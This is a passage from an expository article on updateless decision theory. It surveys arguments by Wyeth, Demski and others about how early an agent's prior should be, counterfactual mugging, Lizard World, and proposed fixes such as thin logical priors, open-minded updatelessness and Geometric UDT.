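The standard for a reasonable prior is also higher for UDT than for an updating agent. Suppose one prior gives Lizard World a 50% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the lizards' reward is $1 million. After a day on Earth, updating agents with either prior would ignore the lizards. Even after a lifetime on Earth, a UDT agent with the first prior would refuse to pay Omega, while one with the second would pay.

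Cole Wyeth makes this point in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025). He expects reasonable priors to eventually agree in practice, but only if agents update. With UDT, he is not sure any class of priors would be safe unless it included near-perfect knowledge of our universe.

### Being wrong about mathematics once

Wyeth's first argument concerns logical uncertainty. If an agent keeps its early beliefs about mathematics as well as those about the world, it may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Wyeth says he "just would not build a robot that way."

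Suppose Omega uses a false mathematical statement instead of a coin. It asks for $100 a week because the statement is false, and would have paid $10,000 a week if it were true. If the agent's prior gives the statement probability p, paying has an expected value of $10,000p − $100(1 − p) a week, which is positive whenever p is above 1/101. An agent whose prior gave the statement a 1% chance will therefore pay $5,200 a year, even if it can now refute the statement in a second. A logical inductor's early probabilities can easily be this far off.

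Early ignorance of mathematics need not be harmful by itself. cousin_it gave the example of two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000. A long calculation reveals which is which. A UDT agent with enough time does the calculation and opens the envelope containing $100. Without enough time, it opens neither, because choosing at random would lose $4,950 on average.

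The agent can use the calculation because its choice after one result doesn't affect what it would have received after the other. Wyeth's argument is strongest for cases like Omega's offer, where the agent's choice after finding the statement false determines what it would have received if the statement were true. The argument also applies when the agent's early beliefs are too poor to connect the calculation with the envelopes, since the agent would then see no reason to rely on the result.

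### A designer who already knows the answer

Wyeth later made a second argument that would apply even to an agent with no mathematical uncertainty. Someone designing an agent already knows a lot about which world is actual. If the agent starts from a much more ignorant prior, it will sometimes give up resources in the actual world to benefit worlds that the designer knows are not real. Wyeth compares this to paying a tax to other universes. The designer gets nothing in return, and the agent will keep doing this even after it sees more evidence.

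Suppose a designer is about to build a robot that Omega will approach every week, and knows that Omega's coin landed tails. A robot that pays will lose $100 a week, so the designer has no reason to build one. If the designer doesn't know the result, a robot that pays has an expected gain of $4,950 a week, and the designer should build it. The argument therefore allows for updateless agents but implies that they should start from what their designer knows. Wyeth similarly advises people who want to adopt UDT themselves to use fairly recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know at the time.

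A defender of UDT can reply that this is the same argument for refusing Omega, applied one step earlier. Omega could have predicted what kind of robot the designer would build if the designer learned that the coin landed tails, and based the prize on that. A designer who always built refusing robots after tails would then receive nothing after heads. Wyeth's conclusion depends on the premise that we care only about our own universe, and someone who accepts the original mugging argument does not have to accept that premise.

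Some supporters of UDT suggest that an agent should do well on average across every mathematically possible universe. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe that such a multiverse exists. Even if it does, he expects agents that try to succeed in all of it to lose out to agents that care only about the universe they are in. He grants that a UDT agent with a lucky prior might become powerful enough to succeed despite this disadvantage. He would still consider this a failure by its builders, because the agent would be using their resources for the sake of worlds they don't believe in.

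### The motive to stop updating

Demski's imaginary critic also replies that an updating agent would want to rewrite itself before the flip so that it would pay Omega. The critic then asks why build agents to update if they would want to stop updating as soon as they could.

One premise is that a UDT agent would have no such motive to change itself. In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem that proved this, and the tiling theorems he and his colleagues have since sketched rely on strong assumptions. He also thought an agent with a broad prior might rewrite itself out of ignorance.

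A commenter on Demski's essay described another way the premise could fail. When a person decides how to program an AI, their choice may correlate mostly with other people's choices. If the AI makes the same decision a thousand years later, its choice may correlate mostly with those of other very advanced AIs. The person may then prefer to fix the action in advance, even if both use UDT and share a prior. Demski replied that tiling results always need some assumption to exclude such cases, and that this one did not seriously damage the idea behind UDT.

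Even if the premise holds, an agent that wants to rewrite itself to stop future updates has no strong reason to undo the ones it has already made, as Wyeth points out. An updating agent that knows it is on Earth gives Lizard World almost no weight, and it would keep that knowledge if it rewrote itself. Likewise, an agent that first hears of Omega's offer after seeing tails expects to gain nothing from deciding to pay on that flip.

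The critic also argues that a UDT agent only departs from what is best in its own world when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason based on the prior may not be good. The critic replies that the agent must trust its prior, since that is the most accurate description of reality it can give. He cites a result by Ben Levinstein suggesting that an agent that judges possible beliefs by how useful they would be for its later decisions will normally rate its own beliefs highest.

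Demski points out that this assumes the agent can write down the alternatives in full. Alice can think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has more information, without knowing what he believes. She can also expect her later beliefs to be more accurate than her present ones. So an agent need not regard its prior as the best available guide to the world. But this alone does not give it a reason to ignore the lizards. An agent can fully trust its later self to recognise Earth and still expect, when it chooses its policy, to end up in Lizard World half the time.

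### How early should the prior be?

Wyeth asks how far back an agent's commitments should reach. He discussed this with many updateless decision theorists over a week and found no agreement. On the strongest view, an agent's commitments should reach back as far as possible, even to before the agent existed, because others may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it.

Suppose someone will build an agent only if they predict that it will later hand over $100, and the agent values its existence at $1,000. If the agent's prior dates from after its creation, it treats its existence as certain and keeps the money, so a reliable predictor would never have built it. An agent with a prior from before its creation hands over the money, because it values doing so at $900 and refusing at nothing.

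Before it existed, the agent knew nothing about the universe except what it could have worked out by pure reason. Wyeth expects a prior from that time to make every problem with strange worlds much worse. Combining the two examples shows that the prior's date can change the agent's behaviour more than once. Suppose the original prior gives Lizard World a 50% chance, the lizards' reward is $10,000, and the agent learns that it is on Earth before it learns how the coin landed.

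| Agent uses its beliefs from | Weight on Lizard World | Response to Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Before it saw Earth | 50% | Refuses |
| After it saw Earth, before it learned the result of the flip | Almost none | Pays |
| After it learned the result | Almost none | Refuses |

Most supporters of UDT would want the behaviour in the middle row. But a date can produce it only because the agent happened to learn about Earth before it learned how the coin landed. If it had learned these facts in the opposite order, every date late enough to exclude the lizards would also have been too late for the mugging.

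Some think the usual prior is too early, but a forum contributor argued that UDT sometimes doesn't forget enough, because an agent that forgot even the laws of its own world could coordinate with more distant versions of itself. The contributor acknowledged that an agent's preferences may stop making sense once it has forgotten so much.

Wyeth considers starting instead from the agent's creation, or shortly afterwards, when it knows basic facts about the universe. The agent could make its commitments then, but no agent can think through every possible commitment at birth. UDT lets it honour commitments it never made, once it has had time to realise that they would have been worthwhile.

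Wyeth also considers an alternative outside UDT, known on the forum as "Son of EDT". An evidential agent uses everything it knows to choose a policy, then rewrites itself to follow that policy. It would do well in Newcomb's problem if it had anticipated facing the problem. But if it could rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, it might do so while it still knew almost nothing, and end up with many of UDT's problems. Wyeth thinks it might do somewhat better with mathematics, since it could use whatever it had proved by the time of each rewrite, and might need to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to rewrite itself. He also leaves open a solution within UDT, a prior designed so that nearly every commitment looks bad until the agent is intelligent enough to judge it.

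## Proposed priors and ways of revising them

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes two ways to make an updateless agent learn. A designer can keep UDT and choose a prior that limits how much the agent's behaviour in one world matters in others, or change the theory so that the agent eventually stops giving weight to worlds its observations have ruled out. Researchers have tried both, but every proposal so far is unfinished.

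### Thin logical priors

An agent can keep its old beliefs about a coin by writing down the probabilities before the flip and using them afterwards. Its old beliefs about mathematics are harder to keep, because it has to compute them, and further computation adds mathematical knowledge to them. Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* describes the result as a change of goals. While the agent doesn't know whether a digit of pi is even, it cares about what would happen in either case. Once it has computed that the digit is even, it no longer cares about the odd case. Because its goals would change in this way, the agent has a reason to rewrite itself before it learns the answer.

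In a logical inductor, the traders do the calculating. Suppose the price of "this distant binary digit of pi is 1" is 50 cents today and falls almost to zero once traders have had time to compute the digit. The agent never recorded the digit as an observation, so it has no observation to set aside. It also can't recover what it would have believed if the calculation had come out the other way.

Benson-Tilsen asks for a *thin logical prior*, a computable prior that would meet four conditions:

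- *It stays updateless.* Longer computation makes the prior more precise but doesn't make it penalise worlds for violating further mathematical facts.
- *It knows what policies lead to.* The agent can use it to compare the consequences of different policies.
- *It can learn from computations.* Given the result of a calculation, however long, the agent can make use of it.
- *It is thin, not small.* A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and uses to decide what to compute next. Such an agent is stable, but only in the trivial sense that it does whatever looked best at one moment.

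The last condition has an exception. A small prior would do if it could learn from later calculations and people understood it well enough.

In a counterfactual mugging that depends on whether a digit of pi is odd, an agent with a thin prior would pay, because the prior would still give the digit a 50% chance of being odd after the agent had computed it. Using the same prior, the agent would also recognise that a bet on the computed answer wins.

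The prior therefore has to encode little mathematical knowledge but a lot about the effects of policies. These requirements conflict to some extent, because the output of Omega's program is also a mathematical fact.

Benson-Tilsen accepts a prior that contains some mathematics from the start. The agent would refuse a mugging based on those facts, but it never held different beliefs about them, so it would not be disagreeing with an earlier version of itself. It is hard to specify a prior that contains those facts and no others. In ordinary probability, someone who knows only that a die has six faces can give each face a 1/6 chance without adding information. Nobody has found an equivalent for mathematics. Benson-Tilsen also suspects that good beliefs about untaken actions may depend partly on human judgement, in which case mathematics alone would not determine the right prior.

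Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction helps with one part of the problem by treating a day of thinking as an observation, but it leaves the agent's early prices as unreliable as before. A thin prior would not help in Lizard World either, because it restricts what the agent knows about mathematics, and the lizards' influence comes from the weight the prior gives to their world.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

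A prior can also leave out a possibility altogether. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin compare becoming aware of such a possibility to discovering a crucial rule halfway through a board game. They worry that early AI systems might rush into commitments before thinking of everything relevant.

A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. This isn't always possible, since the new rule might forbid the next move in the plan. An *open-minded* agent does two things whenever it becomes aware of a new possibility:

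1. It adopts the prior that it now thinks it should have had at the start, if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now.
2. It switches to the policy that this prior rates best from the start, among those that fit what it has already done.

The new possibility gets the probability it deserved before the agent saw any evidence, so this is different from ordinary updating.

Macé and colleagues illustrate the rule with a game of chicken. A predictor foresees how Alice would respond to each of its possible moves, then moves first. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash. She assumes the predictor will respond sensibly to her policy, so she plans to go straight whatever happens and expects it to swerve.

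After the predictor goes straight, Alice thinks of a possibility she had missed, a "crazy" predictor that goes straight whatever she does. Let c be the probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start. A policy of always going straight is worth −10c. A policy of swerving when the predictor goes straight is worth −1, because a sensible predictor would take advantage of it by going straight too. Alice therefore swerves if c is above 1/10.

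An updating agent would swerve even if c were lower, because a sensible predictor would have swerved given Alice's plan to go straight, so she must be facing a crazy one. But if c is 5%, open-minded Alice keeps going and crashes. Judged from the start, her policy loses half a point on average, while swerving loses one point. She has revised her list of possibilities but is still updateless about which of them is true.

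If c is 20%, Alice swerves, and a sensible predictor can exploit this by going straight on purpose, which makes her think of crazy predictors. She then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define an unexploitable version of the rule, which does not revise a policy when doing so would allow such exploitation. With c at 20%, Alice keeps going straight under that version and gets −2 on average. They show that no rule can always be both unexploitable and best from the start, and they prefer the one that is best from the start.

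The rule doesn't determine c. If Alice treats all types of predictor as equally likely, c is 1/2. Reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses when a new one is added. For example, if two hypotheses had probabilities of 60% and 40% and a new one gets 10%, they fall to 54% and 36%. But this doesn't explain why the new hypothesis should get 10%, and critics argue that a new hypothesis can also change the ratios between the old ones.

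The proposal is named after "open-minded Bayesianism", Wenmackers and Romeijn's earlier theory of how beliefs should change when someone thinks of a new hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, show that this theory loses a standard guarantee that beliefs will converge to the true hypothesis. They offer a version that keeps a form of the guarantee.

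In the counterfactual mugging, an open-minded agent that had never thought of Omega can adopt a prior that includes Omega and a fair coin, and then pay. But open-mindedness can also make Lizard World a bigger problem. Suppose an agent has paid Omega for years and only now thinks of the lizards. It decides that they should have had a probability of 1% from the start, and that their reward is $1 million. Refusing now has an expected value of $10,000 and paying about $4,900, so the agent stops paying. If the lizards were in its prior all along, the rule doesn't apply to them. An agent might still reject its old weights after finding better principles for setting priors, but Macé and colleagues leave that extension for future work.

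### Two conditions on learning

LessWrong's entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, uses the name more broadly, for theories that allow some probabilities to change without fully updating on the evidence. It includes Demski's 2024 proposals, which are about possibilities that the agent has already considered but weighted badly.

Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be the result of updating it on everything the agent has observed by time n. Demski defines two conditions:

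- *Learning-UDT:* for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are the ones that UDT would recommend with prior Pₙ.
- *Eventual Learning:* at each time t, the agent follows UDT with prior P_f(t), where f(t) increases without limit.

Under Eventual Learning, the agent's working prior is an earlier state of its own beliefs that advances over time, such as its beliefs from ten weeks ago. Suppose this agent meets the Omega who returns every week about the same coin, and learns in week 1 that the coin landed tails. It pays for ten weeks, losing $1,000, and refuses from week 11, when its working prior first includes the result. If Omega flips a new coin each week, the working prior never includes the latest result, so the agent can keep paying.

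Such an agent also stops obeying the lizards, because ten weeks after it first sees Earth, its working prior gives Lizard World almost no weight. It still pays Omega when the coin was flipped recently. Both results depend on the length of the delay. With f(t) = t, the agent satisfies Eventual Learning by updating on everything immediately, so it never pays. With a delay of a thousand years, it might obey the lizards for its whole life.

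Learning-UDT is stricter because the agent must eventually satisfy P₀, P₁, P₂ and all the later priors. In Lizard World, if the prior gives the lizards a 50% chance and the expected reward is large enough, the agent should refuse Omega forever. After updating on Earth, it should pay. No behaviour can satisfy both priors, so the original prior fails the condition. A prior under which the agent expects repeated muggings on a single coin also fails. Muggings on new coins don't cause this conflict, because updating on last week's result doesn't change what the agent should do about next week's.

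Eventual Learning is therefore an amendment to UDT, while Learning-UDT keeps UDT and restricts its prior. An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning and also follows UDT with its original prior automatically satisfies Learning-UDT. (Demski writes in a footnote that an agent that updates on everything would satisfy Learning-UDT too. As he states the condition, this can't be true if the agent keeps meeting Omega with new coins, since it would go on refusing while P₀ recommended paying.)

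Demski likens a restriction on the prior to a common assumption in learning theory, that the environment contains no traps. A trap is a mistake the agent can never undo. If any unfamiliar door might kill the agent, it has good reason not to open doors, so it never learns what is behind them. Theorists often have to assume there are no traps to prove anything about learning, though nobody thinks this is true of the real world. Demski suggests studying UDT under the similar assumption that one world has limited influence on the agent's behaviour in another. The bound on total influence in locally affine environments is one such limit.

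He also suspects that the assumption might be justified on other grounds. The connection between Omega's simulation and the agent's choice exists in the agent's beliefs, and an agent with limited computing power can hold only finitely many such beliefs at once. This might limit the connections without any extra rule. It is still an open problem whether a prior can be broad enough to learn about situations such as Omega's offer and still satisfy Learning-UDT.

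### Letting hypotheses bargain

Neither condition accounts for how much each payment hurts the agent. The repeated mugging feels worse as it goes on partly because the agent gets poorer while the imagined winner gets very rich. Scott Garrabrant and another forum writer suggested to Demski that the agent could treat the hypotheses in its prior as parties to a negotiation. The negotiation would then set their weights, and the agent might no longer treat a fair coin as 50–50.

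In Demski's toy calculation, the agent has $500, and Omega will visit five times about the same coin. The agent chooses how often to pay to maximise the product of its final wealth in the two branches. If each branch would end up with nothing without an agreement, this is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains.

| Payments | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
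| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays only twice because a third payment would raise its wealth on heads by about 49% but cut its wealth on tails by a third, lowering the product of the two. Ordinary UDT, which adds the wealth in the two branches instead of multiplying it, would pay all five times. The bargaining agent would too if it started with $1,000.

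The weak point is the assumption that each branch would otherwise have nothing. On tails, the agent could keep its $500 by refusing to pay, and paying gets it nothing in that branch. Demski imagines that the payments are part of a larger bargain in which the losing branch gains elsewhere, but he doesn't specify it.

### Geometric UDT

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns the idea into a definite rule. It divides the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, and chooses the policy π that maximises

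∏ᵢ [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)]

where ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together. The fallback policy π_b is what an updating agent would do. Each term is therefore what one hypothesis gains compared with having an agent that updates.

Demski wants to stop the agent from ignoring a hypothesis that turns out to be true. In the earlier example of puppies and rainbows, each hypothesis also valued what the agent made in the other world, so a UDT agent made rainbows everywhere. Under Geometric UDT, making rainbows everywhere would leave the puppy hypothesis 90 points worse off than the fallback would. No alternative to the fallback would benefit both hypotheses, so the agent can do no better than make whatever is valuable in the world it is in.

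Different amounts make a bargain possible. Suppose each hypothesis has a 50% chance. In puppy-world, the agent can make 40 points' worth of puppies or 100 points' worth of rainbows. In rainbow-world, it can make 80 points' worth of puppies or 100 points' worth of rainbows. It can also split its effort between the two.

| Policy | Value if puppies matter | Value if rainbows matter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
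| Fallback: make what is valuable locally | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Ordinary UDT: rainbows everywhere | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Geometric UDT | 60 | 125 | 92.5 |

Under Geometric UDT, the agent makes only rainbows in puppy-world. In rainbow-world, where puppies are easier to make, it spends three quarters of its effort on puppies and the rest on rainbows. The gains are 20 and 25, so their product is 500. No policy that does at least as well as the fallback for both hypotheses has a higher product.

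A UDT agent with a different prior, one that gave puppies a probability of 5/9, could choose the same policy because it would rate no other policy higher. Demski calls the weights that result from the bargain a "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" prior that describes what the agent believes.

One commenter objected that making rainbows everywhere is right in the original example. The commenter argued that if what happens in every world matters equally under both hypotheses, it doesn't matter which world the agent is in, and rainbows take fewer resources. Demski answered that this depends on what the 50% means. If it describes what people want, they should have rainbows. If it describes uncertainty about their true values, he would prefer a policy that is better by those values, whatever they are. He conceded that matching an AI's values to people's true values seems to be an advantage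 only if those values don't extend to other worlds in this way.

The formula can also favor a policy that does worse than the fallback under both hypotheses because, as another commenter noticed, two losses multiply to a positive number. In the example above, making nothing gives (−40) × (−100) = 4,000, which is higher than the bargain's 500. The designer can prevent this by excluding any policy that does worse than the fallback under even one hypothesis.

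A more serious problem arises if two hypotheses are exactly opposed, so that one can gain only if the other loses. Under any policy, at least one of their terms in the product is then zero or negative. A policy that benefits every other hypothesis and leaves these two unchanged has a product of zero, the same as the fallback's, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. A very broad prior could contain an exact opposite for every hypothesis, and then no policy would benefit all of them. Demski suggests requiring agreement only from a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, but he hasn't said how to choose one.

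He also considers raising each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability, which gives more probable hypotheses more weight and makes the result depend less on how the designer divides the prior into hypotheses. The division still matters in the counterfactual mugging. If a single hypothesis covers both results of the coin flip, the agent pays, because paying gains $4,950 on average under that hypothesis. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses, because under the tails hypothesis paying loses $100 and gains nothing.

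In the Lizard World problem, whether a Geometric UDT agent pays Omega depends on the fallback agent. Suppose Earth and Lizard World are separate hypotheses and the fallback agent updates on everything, including the coin. It refuses to pay Omega, so in Lizard World it gets the lizards' reward. Paying would lose that reward and gain nothing in Lizard World. Because Geometric UDT doesn't let any hypothesis do worse than it would under the fallback, the agent has to refuse even if Lizard World has a one-in-a-billion chance, even though an ordinary UDT agent might pay. If the fallback agent instead updates on seeing Earth but not on the coin, it pays Omega. The Geometric UDT agent then pays too, because refusing would be a loss on Earth.

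In February 2026, Demski suggested dividing the prior according to what the agent is unsure it cares about. If the agent has no such uncertainty, there is one hypothesis and the rule becomes ordinary UDT. If the agent wants to do well in the real world, whichever that is, the result of the coin is part of what it is unsure about, so the agent can refuse Omega. This gives a reason for choosing one division over another, but Demski says he hasn't worked out the details.

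### Starting from later beliefs

Wyeth's simpler advice is to start UDT from fairly recent beliefs. As shown earlier, an agent that starts from the beliefs it held after seeing Earth but before learning the coin's result can ignore the lizards and still pay Omega.

This prior is fixed, unlike the moving prior in Eventual Learning. If Omega flips a coin the day after the chosen date and returns every week to ask for payment, the agent pays forever. The agent is also stuck with whatever it believed about mathematics on that date, and Wyeth doesn't give a general rule for choosing the date.

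The evidential agent that rewrites itself to follow its chosen policy ("Son of EDT") would in effect set the date itself. It commits to paying if it hears of Omega's offer before learning how the coin landed, but has no reason to if it hears of the offer only after seeing tails.

A causal agent has an earlier deadline for committing to pay. LessWrong treats Omega's simulation as starting from a copy of the agent. Before Omega makes the copy, a causal agent agrees to commit because doing so can influence what the copy does. After that, committing can't influence the copy, so the agent refuses even if nobody has seen the coin. The evidential agent can still agree at this stage, provided it believes its choice and the copy's are correlated.

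Wyeth sees two ways to keep a self-rewriting agent from locking in terrible commitments while it knows almost nothing. Designers could prevent it from rewriting itself until it knows roughly as much as they do, or they could give it a prior that makes it cautious about rewriting. Wyeth also thinks that repeated rewrites might leave a policy that is hard to understand, but that people could still analyse how it behaves on the problems they care about.

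### Does changing the prior bring back inconsistency?

Demski's imaginary critic argues that any departure from a fixed prior gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself. For example, suppose the agent with the ten-week delay knows before the flip that Omega will visit a hundred times about a single coin. By its prior, paying every time is worth $495,000, but it can foresee that it will stop after ten payments, which is worth only $49,500. It would therefore give up to $445,500 to rewrite itself so that it never stops paying.

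Geometric UDT creates a similar conflict between the agent's beliefs and its policy. In the example above, rainbows everywhere scores 100 under the agent's honest prior, and the bargain scores 92.5. The agent can follow the bargained weights consistently from then on, but only by continuing to choose something it believes is worse on average.

Macé and colleagues name three conditions, at least one of which they think must hold before an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded:

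- Staying open-minded takes more computing power.
- The agent expects that staying open-minded could give it beliefs or preferences it now rejects.
- Others treat it differently. A fixed policy may be easier to simulate, for instance, which would make the commitment more effective.

The last of these applies to Alice if the predictor can exploit her revisions. So in some situations, open-minded updatelessness also gives an agent a reason to replace it.

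Learning-UDT avoids the inconsistency because the agent never leaves its original prior, but the critic objects that the designer has to exclude worlds that may be possible. Demski answers the objection about consistency by saying that the agent may not know which prior it endorses. He illustrates this with a thought experiment in which people have discovered exactly what they value and can build a UDT agent to pursue it. The critic suggests that they give the agent their own prior, since a broader one would make it give things up for worlds they don't believe in, and a narrower one might stop it from making trades they would want.

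But people don't know exactly what their own prior is. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates that they consider equally likely, one giving Lizard World a 50% chance and the other 0.1%. The lizards' reward is $100,000, and Omega's offer is worth $4,950 on Earth.

| Prior the AI uses | Value of paying Omega | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard World at 50% | $2,475 | $50,000 |
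| Lizard World at 0.1% | about $4,945 | $100 |
| Equal mixture of the two | about $3,710 | $25,050 |

An AI that used the mixture without ever updating on which candidate was right would refuse to pay Omega in both cases. If people's real prior was the one at 0.1%, they would want the AI to pay. The critic therefore agrees that the AI should learn which prior is theirs and then use it.

Demski replies that the critic has just accepted his theory. People are in the same position as that AI. They are still working out which prior is right, so they should revise their prior as they learn more about this. He thinks "uncertainty about our own beliefs" is a slightly wrong description, because an agent could know exactly what its prior was and still doubt that it should endorse it.

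This explains why an agent might reasonably want its later self to use a different prior. Someone who expects to learn that a prior was a mistake has no reason to bind themselves to it. But the critic could propose combining all the candidate priors into one larger prior and never revising it. Demski's example gives a reason not to do this, though it doesn't show which discoveries should count as corrections to the prior and which as ordinary facts about the world.

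He offers a partial test for coins. A flip is fair if it belongs naturally to a series in which heads and tails come up about equally often, with no other pattern the agent could exploit. Seeing one coin land tails doesn't count against the prior of one half, so the agent should still pay. If heads came up 900 times in 1,000 flips, the prior would have been wrong. Lizard World doesn't obviously belong to any such series, so the test doesn't show whether seeing Earth means that the prior gave the lizards too much weight or only that the agent didn't end up there.

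Demski (2026) leaves this question open. He considers UDT's need for a prior a real disadvantage, since causal and evidential agents can choose using only their current beliefs. One solution he mentions is for the agent to keep both its current beliefs and the prior it currently endorses, so that it can revise either. He also suggests that an agent's earlier and later choices could serve the same purpose while being based on different beliefs about it, so the agent could disagree with its earlier self to some extent and still be a single agent.

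The table compares how the proposals handle a single mugging and a Lizard World whose reward would make ordinary UDT refuse.

| Proposal | Counterfactual mugging | Lizard World | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin logical prior | Pays, even on a digit of pi | Refuses Omega | Nobody has constructed one |
| Open-minded updatelessness | Pays | Refuses Omega; may start doing so on first thinking of the lizards | How to set the revised prior |
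| Learning-UDT | Pays on new coins | Excludes priors that cause the problem | Whether a broad enough prior exists |
| Eventual Learning | Pays until its working prior includes the result | Pays Omega on recent coins once its working prior includes seeing Earth | How long the delay should be |
| Geometric UDT | Pays if one hypothesis covers both results | Depends on what the fallback agent updates on | How to divide the prior and handle opposed hypotheses |
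| UDT with a later prior | Pays if it learned the result after the chosen date | Pays Omega on later coins if it saw Earth before that date | Which date to choose |
| Evidential agent that chooses its future policy | Pays if it committed before learning the result | Pays Omega if it committed after seeing Earth and before learning the result | How to prevent rash early commitments |
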